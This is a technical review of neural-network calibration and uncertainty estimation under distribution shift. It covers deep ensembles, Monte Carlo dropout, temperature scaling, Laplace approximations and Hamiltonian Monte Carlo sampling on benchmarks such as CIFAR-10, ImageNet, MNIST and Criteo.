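The design does not need a calibrated steering network because it detects unfamiliar images rather than likely prediction errors. A newly painted wall may therefore trigger the fallback even if the robot could have steered past it easily. Worn brakes could make predictions wrong without triggering the fallback, because this kind of concept shift does not change how the images look.

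## 2019: the first large comparison under shift

By 2019, there were several methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, but their developers had tested them on different networks and rarely under a gradual shift. Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind compared seven methods on images, text, advertising records and bacterial DNA. For the images and advertising records, they moved the test data away from the training data in steps and measured calibration at each step, which would stay the same if confidence fell as fast as accuracy. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse under shift, though by very different amounts.

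The table lists the methods and the approximate amount of computation each needs, relative to a single ordinary network, which counts as 1. Here k is the number of random runs that a method averages.

| Method | How it makes a prediction | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One run, with the softmax output as confidence | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | The same run, with scores divided by a temperature fitted on unshifted data | 1 | 1 |
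| Monte Carlo dropout | Average of k runs with random units switched off | k | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | Average of ten separately trained networks | 10 | 10 |
| Variational inference | Average of k runs with weights drawn from learned bell curves | k | 2 |
| Last-layer dropout | One run up to the last layer, then k runs of that layer with random inputs switched off | Slightly over 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer variational inference | One run up to the last layer, then k draws of that layer's weights | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 |

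For photographs, Ovadia and colleagues set k to 128, so dropout took 128 runs per photograph, compared with ten for the ensemble, but it needed only one trained network. Further tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, showed little benefit from more than about five runs. They tuned settings such as the dropout rate separately for each method, using log loss on held-out data, but did not tune them on ImageNet.

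### Corrupted photographs

The shifted photographs used corruptions from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which describes 15 main types in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) and one extra type for each group. Gaussian noise imitates a picture taken in low light, motion blur a fast-moving camera, and frost a lens coated with ice crystals. Each type has five strengths, from barely noticeable to nearly destructive. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types at all five strengths, which gave them 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The photographs kept their original labels, and the networks had not trained on any of the corruptions.

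Each method thus has 80 ECE values per dataset, one for each combination of corruption type and strength. A quarter of these values, from 20 corrupted test sets, lie above the upper quartile. Because the quartile is calculated across test sets rather than individual photographs, it gives frost and JPEG compression equal weight, however often each occurs in practice. Strong corruptions account for most of the values above the quartile, but strength is only a rough guide to difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that AlexNet, an early image network, misclassified 56.5% of photographs with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, averaged over the five strengths.

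| ECE across corrupted versions | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
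| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

The advantage of ensembles is clearest in the upper quartiles, where their ECE is little more than a third of a single network's on both datasets. Under milder corruption they have no such lead. On CIFAR-10, dropout has a slightly lower median ECE, and at the lower quartile dropout, temperature scaling and variational inference all have lower ECE than ensembles. Someone expecting only mild corruption would have had little reason to use ten networks to improve calibration, though ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift.

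Temperature scaling lost much of its benefit as the corruptions grew stronger, as expected for a correction fitted to clean photographs. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by more than 60%, but the upper quartile by less than 40%. In the team's tables for the photographs, it has a lower ECE than the uncorrected network at every quartile. The tables therefore don't support the claim by two team members, Snoek and Nado (2020), on Google's research blog that it often made calibration worse on shifted data. Ensembles did much better than temperature scaling under severe corruption.

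The weakness persists in recent networks. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs, under simulated cloud and other disturbances. Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles counteracted the loss of calibration.

On ImageNet, dropout reduced the median ECE from the single network's 0.102 to 0.043, but its median Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.754 compared with 0.733. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy, while its predictions were less informative about which object was in the picture. Ensembles improved on the single network in both respects, with a median Brier score of 0.667. Without tuning on ImageNet, it is hard to know whether a different dropout rate or a larger network would have removed dropout's disadvantage.

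The last-layer methods add little computation, but on CIFAR-10 they did about as badly as a single network. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout had a lower ECE than the single network at all three quartiles and roughly matched temperature scaling, so Ovadia and colleagues are too harsh when they describe the last-layer methods as worse than the single network on shifted photographs in general. The weak results are probably due to all the random runs sharing the earlier layers. If fog makes those layers extract the features of a truck from a picture of a car, every run starts from those features.

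Quartiles computed over all corruption strengths can make the remaining miscalibration look small. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of the CIFAR-10 experiment with an 18-layer network, four-member ensembles and five random seeds, and reports results for the strongest corruptions separately.

| CIFAR-10 rerun | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, strongest corruptions | ECE, strongest corruptions |
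|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |

The methods rank in the same order as in 2019, but the ensemble's ECE is almost thirty times higher on the corrupted photographs than on clean ones. The ensemble was right 57.5% of the time, and if it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 78%. Its members disagreed more on the corrupted photographs, by a factor of nearly five on the entropy-based measure, but this response to the shift was far too small to keep the ensemble calibrated. Its ECE on the clean test set was below 1%, so checking only that set would not have revealed the problem.

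### Digits and variational inference

Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST's handwritten digits by increasing angles, or slid them sideways so that pixels leaving one edge reappeared at the other. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the original test digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin, ahead of ensembles. It did better because its confidence was lower overall and it was much less often confidently wrong, although it was no more accurate than the other methods on the shifted digits.

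Variational inference was hard to use on anything larger. For CIFAR-10, the team gave a learned distribution to only one layer in each block of the network, removed batch normalization (a standard step that rescales signals between layers), changed the type of unit and tuned the starting values carefully. The CIFAR-10 results therefore compare different networks as well as different methods. The team could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet or with the type of network they used for text.

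Later work has removed some of this difficulty. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) presents IVON, a training algorithm that fits a bell curve to every weight with nearly the same amount of computation as ordinary training. A 50-layer network trained this way on ImageNet had an ECE of 0.022, compared with 0.038 and 0.066 for the same network trained with two standard algorithms. This shows that variational inference can work at this scale, but the test photographs were unshifted, so the results don't show that its advantage on rotated digits carries over.

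### Advertising data

The largest dataset came from Criteo, an advertising company, and contains 37 million records of advertisements shown to users. Each record has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. The network predicts whether the user clicked, which happened about a quarter of the time. Ovadia and colleagues shifted the data by randomly replacing categorical feature values, and raised the probability of replacement in steps. This roughly imitates how products and websites appear and disappear over time.

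| Criteo, across shifted versions | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 | 0.395 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.373 | 0.393 |

Here dropout had the lowest ECE, and ensembles did no better than a single network. Temperature scaling gave a higher ECE and Brier score than the uncorrected network at every quartile. This can happen when a network is slightly underconfident on familiar data. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which also raises confidence on the shifted data, where the network is already overconfident.

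Ensembles look better on the Brier score, and its miscalibration term was also lower for them than for most other methods over most of the range of shifts. The two measures of calibration can disagree because the ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the miscalibration term averages their squares. Suppose one method is off by 10 percentage points on every prediction, and another is off by 20 points on half of them and exact on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.10, but the squared gaps average 0.01 for the first method and 0.02 for the second. The ensembles may therefore have had fewer large gaps. Once the shift replaced more than 60% of the categorical features, dropout overtook the ensembles on the Brier score as well.

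The Brier scores in the table add the squared errors for both outcomes, click and no click. A constant forecast that gave every advertisement a 25% chance of a click would score 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.38. All four methods have upper quartiles above that, so each did worse than the constant forecast on at least a quarter of the shifted versions. The single network did worse even at the median. Under the heavier shifts, the network should no longer have been in use, and that mattered more than the choice of method.

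Full variational inference failed on this dataset. Its ECE was 0.254 at all three quartiles, close to the share of users who clicked. A network that predicted "no click" with near certainty every time would have about the same ECE.

### Classes the networks had never seen

The tests on text and DNA used inputs from unfamiliar classes, for which every label the model can assign is wrong. Ovadia and colleagues trained a text classifier on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of online discussion posts. They then mixed test posts on those topics with posts on the other ten, or with sentences from an unrelated collection, and measured how accuracy rose as they discarded the less confident predictions. Ensembles clearly had the best tradeoff between accuracy and the number of predictions kept. Only ensembles made predictions that were consistently more spread out on the unfamiliar topics than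 on the familiar ones. The two last-layer methods did worse than a single network, especially on the unrelated sentences.

When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified pictures of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the most spread-out predictions of all the methods compared. This is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because a temperature above 1 spreads out predictions on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and a fallback trigger depends on how much predictions differ between the two groups.

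The DNA test was the hardest. The networks learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria from short genetic sequences with about 80% accuracy, and were then tested on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best and dropout came second. Yet even for ensembles, more than 35% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, and a fallback trigger set at 0.9 would have let them through. The share of wrong predictions depends on how many unfamiliar sequences are in the mix.

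### Is an ensemble just a bigger network?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked whether the extra weights alone explained the ensemble's success. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters (the small pattern detectors that a network slides across an image) in the single network and the dropout network. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals, so they did not match the ensembles.

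This control counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but it covers only one dataset and one increase in size. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights in most layers, because each filter also has twice as many inputs, so the wider networks were still less than half the size of the ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues later found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a suitably chosen larger network can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and robustness.

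Ten networks may also be more than necessary. Ovadia and colleagues built ensembles of up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the improvement. They measured this by the Brier score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under increasing Gaussian blur, which is only one of the 16 corruptions. The result agrees with what Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found on unshifted photographs.

### How far the results reach

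The strongest evidence is that calibration generally declines under shift. It worsened on every image dataset, and good calibration on unshifted test data did not predict which methods would stay calibrated. The evidence for ensembles is also strong on severely corrupted photographs and on unfamiliar text and DNA, but the digits and the advertising data are exceptions. Ovadia and colleagues therefore say that ensembles "seem to perform the best across most metrics", a more cautious claim than later work often attributes to them.

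Ovadia and colleagues released predictions from five independently trained models per method for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the advertising data, but only one set per method for ImageNet. Readers therefore can't tell how much the ImageNet results would change with another training run, though the gap between ensembles and the other methods is wide enough that it would probably remain.

All the graded shifts were synthetic, and all the tasks were classification, so the comparison does not cover regression tasks, such as a robot estimating a distance. Roschewitz and colleagues later found that ensembling was also among the most effective methods on natural shifts, such as new medical scanners.

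The experiments rank the methods but don't explain the ranking. Two NeurIPS reviewers asked why variational inference did so well on digits but not elsewhere, since without an explanation, nobody can predict which method will suit a new dataset. Another reviewer expected that exact Bayesian inference would not degrade under shift at all, and blamed the approximations in variational inference and dropout for the degradation. The comparison included no method close to exact inference, so it could not test that idea.

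## 2018 to 2021: theory and near-exact Bayesian inference

The 2019 comparison left open why calibration declines under shift and whether exact Bayesian inference would do better than the approximations. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proved several results about a network's confidence far from its training data, and one team used a very large amount of computation to sample a network's posterior almost exactly. The clearest results from the sampling are about accuracy, and a loss of accuracy does not by itself make a network miscalibrated, because confidence may fall by the same amount.

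### Confidence far from the training data

Many image networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. As long as no unit switches between these two states, each of the network's raw scores is an affine function of the input, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant. The on-off patterns of the units divide the space of inputs into regions, and a finite number of units has only finitely many patterns. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction:

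1. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves away from the origin along a straight line.
2. Each region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The moving input therefore can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the raw score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change.
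4. Let k* be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over every other class grows without limit as α increases.
5. Softmax turns these leads into the confidence

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*} e^{-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_k)\cdot x\;-\;(a_{k^*}-a_k)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1.$$

The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest v_k · x. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Even a small difference is enough, since with two classes and a lead of 0.1α, confidence rises from 0.73 at α = 10 to 0.99995 at α = 100. Temperature scaling does not prevent this. A temperature of 2 only halves the lead, so the network reaches the same confidence about twice as far out.

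Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data. To measure how far out the effect begins, they multiplied images of random noise by the smallest number that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when the team moved their pixel values back into the allowed range, at least 98.7% of them still received a confidence above 95% on each of four datasets. Networks can therefore be highly confident on meaningless input even within the valid pixel range. The experiment provides little evidence about moderate shifts, such as fog on a road, because those images look nothing like random noise.

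Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the highest-confidence variations they could find near each one. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy hardly changed. Its average confidence on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, fell from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like its training data, confidence stayed at 76%. The scaling effect also remained, although the noise had to be multiplied by about 45 instead of 8 to produce it.

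### A ceiling from Gaussian weights

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps confidence below 1. Their analysis covers two classes and uses the same formula as the Laplace approximation, in which confidence depends on the mean gap m between the raw scores and on the variance s of that gap. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and s in proportion to distance squared, so the ratio of m to the square root of s approaches a constant.

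A classifier with a single feature x and a single weight is enough to see this. If the weight has mean μ and variance v, then m = μx and s = vx², so the gap after the correction for uncertainty is

$$\frac{\mu x}{\sqrt{1+\pi v x^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\pi v/8}} \quad\text{as } x\to\infty.$$

With a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the limit is 3.19, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.96. With a variance of 4, the limit is 1.60 and the confidence is 0.83. Both confidences are below 1 but well above 0.5, which would indicate no information. Lowering the confidence to 0.6 would take a variance of about 62.

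For a network in which only the last layer has uncertain weights, the bound becomes

$$\text{confidence far away} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-c}}, \qquad c=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}.$$

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights, and λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If the training data constrain the weights tightly in even one direction, λ_min is small and the bound can be too close to 1 to be of much use.

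Treating only the last layer as uncertain adds little computing time. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test photographs took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and at least 100 seconds when every layer was uncertain. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks that distinguish between two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, using noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. The average confidence was 98.9% for the ordinary network, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with the last-layer Laplace approximation.

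The improvement came with lower confidence on familiar photographs, where the average fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. A wider distribution over the weights lowers confidence on all inputs, and the team chose the width partly using noise images. On a similar pair of MNIST digits, confidence on the familiar test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. If the network classified nearly all of those digits correctly, as networks usually do on MNIST, it had become clearly underconfident.

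The proof does not extend to more than two classes. In experiments with ten or a hundred classes, the last-layer method usually lowered confidence on distant noise too, but with the full set of MNIST digits, confidence stayed at 99.9%. A version with uncertain weights in all layers reduced it to 55.6%.

### Adding infinitely many features

The ceiling exists because the mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate, so confidence can fall to one half only if the variance grows faster than the square of distance. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieved this faster growth by adding infinitely many ReLU features to a trained network. The features switch on one after another as the input moves outward, and each has a random weight with mean zero.

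A feature that switches on at distance c contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². With features at every distance from zero outward, the total at x is proportional to

$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

The added variance grows with the cube of the distance from the origin, so it is almost zero near the origin, where the method places the training data. The extra features don't have to be built or trained, because their combined effect is a Gaussian process with a simple formula. The added term has mean zero, so it leaves the network's average output unchanged. For any number of classes C, confidence tends to 1/C as distance grows.

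The table continues the one-feature example with a mean weight of 2. The last column adds a variance of 0.1x³ to a weight variance of 1.

| Distance x | Fixed weight | Weight variance 1 | Weight variance 4 | Weight variance 1 plus cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

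Even with the cubic term, confidence rises at first as inputs move away from the training data, and falls only much further out. A guarantee about the limit therefore gives little assurance for a robot in a moderately unfamiliar scene. Kristiadi and colleagues recognized that the term barely changes predictions near the data, and they applied it to the network's internal signals as well as the pixels. An image can be close to the training data pixel by pixel and still produce unusual internal signals.

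This version helped most with unfamiliar classes. The test used a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, averaged over five datasets. For a CIFAR-10 network, that share was 29.8% with the last-layer Laplace approximation and 24.2% with the repair, compared with 51.0% for a deep ensemble. The gains were smaller on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, where the classes are familiar and calibration is the relevant measure. The best results on unfamiliar classes also required tuning on noise images, which slightly worsened the ECE on familiar classes.

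### Ensembles and continuous predictions

The theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to each member of a deep ensemble. Far enough out in almost any direction, each member assigns nearly all its probability to one class, so the ensemble's confidence tends to the share of members that predict the most common class. If four out of five members predict the same class, the confidence tends to 0.8, and if all five do, it tends to 1.

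When the members estimate a continuous quantity, their outputs eventually follow straight lines. Far out, member j predicts $a_j + b_j\alpha$ for the input αx. The constants $a_j$ soon matter little, and the standard deviation of the predictions is approximately

$$\alpha \cdot \operatorname{sd}(b_1,\dots,b_M).$$

The spread grows in proportion to distance. If the true quantity also follows a straight line or levels off, the error grows at most linearly, and the spread may grow as fast as the error. If the true quantity grows as the square of distance, so does the error, and the ratio of spread to error approaches zero.

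For example, a vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. Suppose three networks learned this relation at speeds up to 10 metres per second, where the stopping distance is 10 metres, and beyond that speed their predictions continue in straight lines with slopes of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2.

| Speed (m/s) | Average prediction (m) | True stopping distance (m) | Error (m) | Spread of members (m) | Error divided by spread |
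|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 20 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 1.63 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 3.27 | 12.2 |

At speeds above about 13.3 metres per second, the true distance is more than two standard deviations from the average. Uncertainty increases with speed, as a designer would want, but a trigger that uses the standard deviation as the typical error would act far too late.

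The same limit applies to Monte Carlo dropout with ReLUs, because every run uses a network of this kind. It also applies to the Gaussian weights in the first paper by Kristiadi and colleagues, where the variance grows quadratically with distance, so the standard deviation grows linearly. With the cubic term, the standard deviation grows as distance to the power 1.5, which is still too slow to match an error that grows as distance squared.

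### Sampling the posterior

These proofs concern approximations to the posterior. To study the posterior itself, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method whose samples come from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. It treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where weights with a high posterior probability lie on low ground:

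1. Give the particle a push of random strength and direction.
2. Follow its motion in many small steps, and at each step compute the slope of the landscape from all the training data.
3. At the end of the path, accept the new weights or keep the old ones, with a probability that corrects for errors made by the small steps.
4. Record the weights and push again.

One long run of this procedure is called a chain. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 240. Each sample took 70,248 small steps. The experiment ran on 512 specialized processors and used as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks. The team intended it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical method.

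To make HMC work, they replaced ReLUs with a smooth unit called Swish, used about four fifths of the training photographs, and left out the usual random cropping and flipping. Their single network therefore classified only 83% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 94% in the 2026 rerun by Zamyatin and colleagues. The experiment also does not directly test the theorems about ReLUs, because Swish networks are not exactly affine in any region.

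| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, clean photographs | Accuracy, average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC had the highest accuracy on clean photographs and the best log loss. On corrupted photographs it had the lowest average accuracy, almost the same as a single network's, and under strong corruption it fell behind the single network. Langevin sampling, which takes less compute but samples the posterior less exactly, did best under strong corruption. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that when Bayesian methods do well on corrupted data, it may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly.

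The evidence on calibration is much weaker. On clean photographs, HMC's ECE was similar to that of the other averaging methods, and HMC was somewhat underconfident. On corrupted photographs, its log loss was poor, but the team describes the ECE results as mixed. Log loss penalizes wrong predictions as well as wrong confidence, so the poor log loss may partly reflect lost accuracy. HMC's confidence separated familiar photographs from house numbers slightly better than the ensemble's did (AUROC 0.881 against 0.853). The experiment refutes the idea that exact inference would protect accuracy under shift, but it does not show that exact inference worsens calibration.

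### Inputs that never varied in training

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the HMC experiment, looks for the cause of the Bayesian network's poor performance under shift. It begins with the experiment's most striking case. On clean photographs, the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, which people can still recognize, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

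Their explanation starts with the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are always black and so always have the value zero. A weight that multiplies one of these pixels has no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore contain no information about the weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Every sampled network has a random weight at that position.

This does no harm until noise brightens the corners. Suppose 64 pixels that were always black take the value 1, and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1. In a sampled network, these pixels together add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √64 = 0.8 to the input of each first-layer unit. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, and because these weights don't affect the fit to the training data, the penalty shrinks them to zero. The corners then have no effect on the ordinary network's output,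 however bright they become.

Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel the disturbance, even though the random weights average to zero. This is because it passes through units that treat positive and negative inputs differently, and then through later layers. In a model that is linear in its weights, the disturbance would cancel, and the average prediction would match the prediction from ordinary training.

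Constant pixels are an extreme case of a more general problem. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference between them. Once noise makes the pixels unequal, that difference, which is random in every sampled network, affects the network's output. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any weighted sum of inputs that is constant in training. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, it arises when the sum is constant in every small patch.

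They tested the explanation on MNIST by adding noise in selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most reduced the accuracy of a Bayesian network and an ordinary one at a similar rate. Noise along the 50 in which the images varied least hardly affected the ordinary network but made the Bayesian one much worse. The explanation also fits the pattern across corruptions, since Bayesian networks had the most trouble with noise and much less with rotated or shifted digits. It fits pixelation less directly, because pixelation makes the pixels within each block equal and disturbs familiar patterns mainly at the edges between blocks.

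Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average ordinary networks, all of which have small weights in the unused directions. The small weights help accuracy, but they also mean the members can agree on an input that contains something entirely new. Random weights would make the members disagree, but would also make them misclassify pictures that are still easy to recognize.

The problem also occurred without artificial corruptions. On photographs of house numbers, a convolutional Bayesian network trained on MNIST was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one. For the shift between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs with nine of the same classes, the Bayesian network was more accurate than the ordinary one but less accurate than an ensemble.

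The follow-up provides clearer evidence about calibration than the original experiment, although it used smaller networks. The Bayesian network's average ECE across corruptions of CIFAR-10 was lower than an ordinary network's, but under strong corruption its ECE was much higher than an ensemble's. On the strongest pixelation and on impulse noise, it had worse ECE and log loss than even the ordinary network, so in those cases it lost calibration as well as accuracy.

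### Priors that follow the data

If the posterior equals the prior in directions the data leave open, a better prior should help. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose one for the first layer, called EmpCov, that is narrow wherever the training inputs hardly varied:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, and α and ε are constants. In a direction where the inputs have variance σ², the prior variance of the weights is ασ² + ε, so for a pixel that never changed it is just ε, which is small. If ε is 0.0001, the standard deviation of each weight in the example with 64 pixels falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the standard deviation of the total disturbance falls from 0.8 to 0.08.

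The new prior improved accuracy under most corruptions, especially noise, and made a Bayesian network on CIFAR-10 about as accurate as a deep ensemble. Among the Bayesian variants, only the network with this prior consistently matched the ensemble's ECE and log loss, so in this case accuracy and calibration improved together. When contrast was reduced, the Bayesian network was still less accurate than an ordinary one. A convolutional network on MNIST gained little, and for that case the team designed another prior, which restricts the sum of the weights in each filter to limit the effect of an overall change in brightness.

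EmpCov treats directions with little variation in the training data as unimportant and directions with a lot of variation as safe to use. This fails when a feature varies strongly in training but is misleading in use. One test used a version of MNIST in which a few added pixels reveal the correct digit during training and disappear afterwards. In a fully connected network, EmpCov reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, below the 88.7% of ordinary training. A narrow prior can also weaken the limit on confidence far from the training data, because that limit depends on the smallest variance in any direction.

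Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had suggested a different remedy, which was to concentrate the posterior on the best-fitting weights. They observed that a single HMC sample fits the training data less well than an ordinary trained network, and that averaging samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. On MNIST digits with heavy noise, a single sample classified about 20% correctly and an ordinary network nearly 60%. Concentrating the posterior closed the gap in that experiment, but in the follow-up it helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with other corruptions and made little difference on average.

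### Whether the chains had converged

HMC draws from the exact posterior only in the long run, and no test can prove that a chain has run for long enough, as Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues acknowledged. They compared the variation between chains with the variation within each one. The chains agreed well for 91% of the predicted probabilities on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Some weights differed greatly between chains, but the researchers considered this less important because only predictions matter to a user.

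Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, repeated the check on corrupted photographs, using the HMC team's released samples. All three chains gave the same label to 90% of clean photographs but to less than 60% under some corruptions. To test whether the limited number of samples could explain this, Sharma and colleagues built artificial chains by drawing at random from the first chain, and these agreed on more than 94% of photographs under every corruption. The real chains differed in accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on some corruptions, and one chain was less robust than the other two throughout. They conclude that each chain had explored only part of the posterior.

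An 8-point difference between chains is large compared with the 6 points by which HMC trailed the ensemble on average. More chains might have found other kinds of predictions, and averaging over them could have narrowed that gap. The 25-point gap on pixelation is harder to explain this way. The argument about constant inputs does not depend on the sampler, because it is a proof about the exact posterior. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the accuracy loss than on its existence. The calibration of an exactly sampled network under shift is even less certain, since the ECE results were already mixed and come from the same three chains.

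Sharma and colleagues also asked whether all of a network's weights need to be random. Using the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, they compared a network whose weights were all random with one that had random weights only in its first and last layers. The second network had 900 times fewer random weights and a slightly better log loss, including on corrupted photographs. With another approximation, SWAG, a network with random weights only in its early layers also did better than the fully random one. For both approximations, the ECE rose as the corruptions grew stronger, whichever layers were random. Some partly random networks were still better calibrated than the fully random ones.

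## 2020 to 2022: why ensembles help, and single-network alternatives

Deep ensembles kept more of their accuracy on corrupted photographs than nearly exact samples from the posterior did, so closeness to Bayesian inference cannot explain their success. Another popular explanation is that separately trained networks make different mistakes. Some researchers who tested this idea concluded that a single larger network can do as well. Other researchers tried to detect unfamiliar inputs by running one network once, because a robot may lack the time and memory to run five.

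### Separate starts and different functions

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) proposed in *Deep Ensembles* that networks trained from different random starting weights learn different functions, so they give different answers on some inputs. If so, using dropout or drawing weights from a bell curve around one trained network would sample only slight variations of a single function.

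They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by counting how often two networks gave different labels. Copies saved at different points in one training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed far more often, though they were about equally accurate. They also made variants of each trained network by applying dropout, moving its weights in random directions, and drawing weights from two kinds of bell curve fitted to the weights from late in training. Some variants had weights quite far from the original's, but their predictions remained similar.

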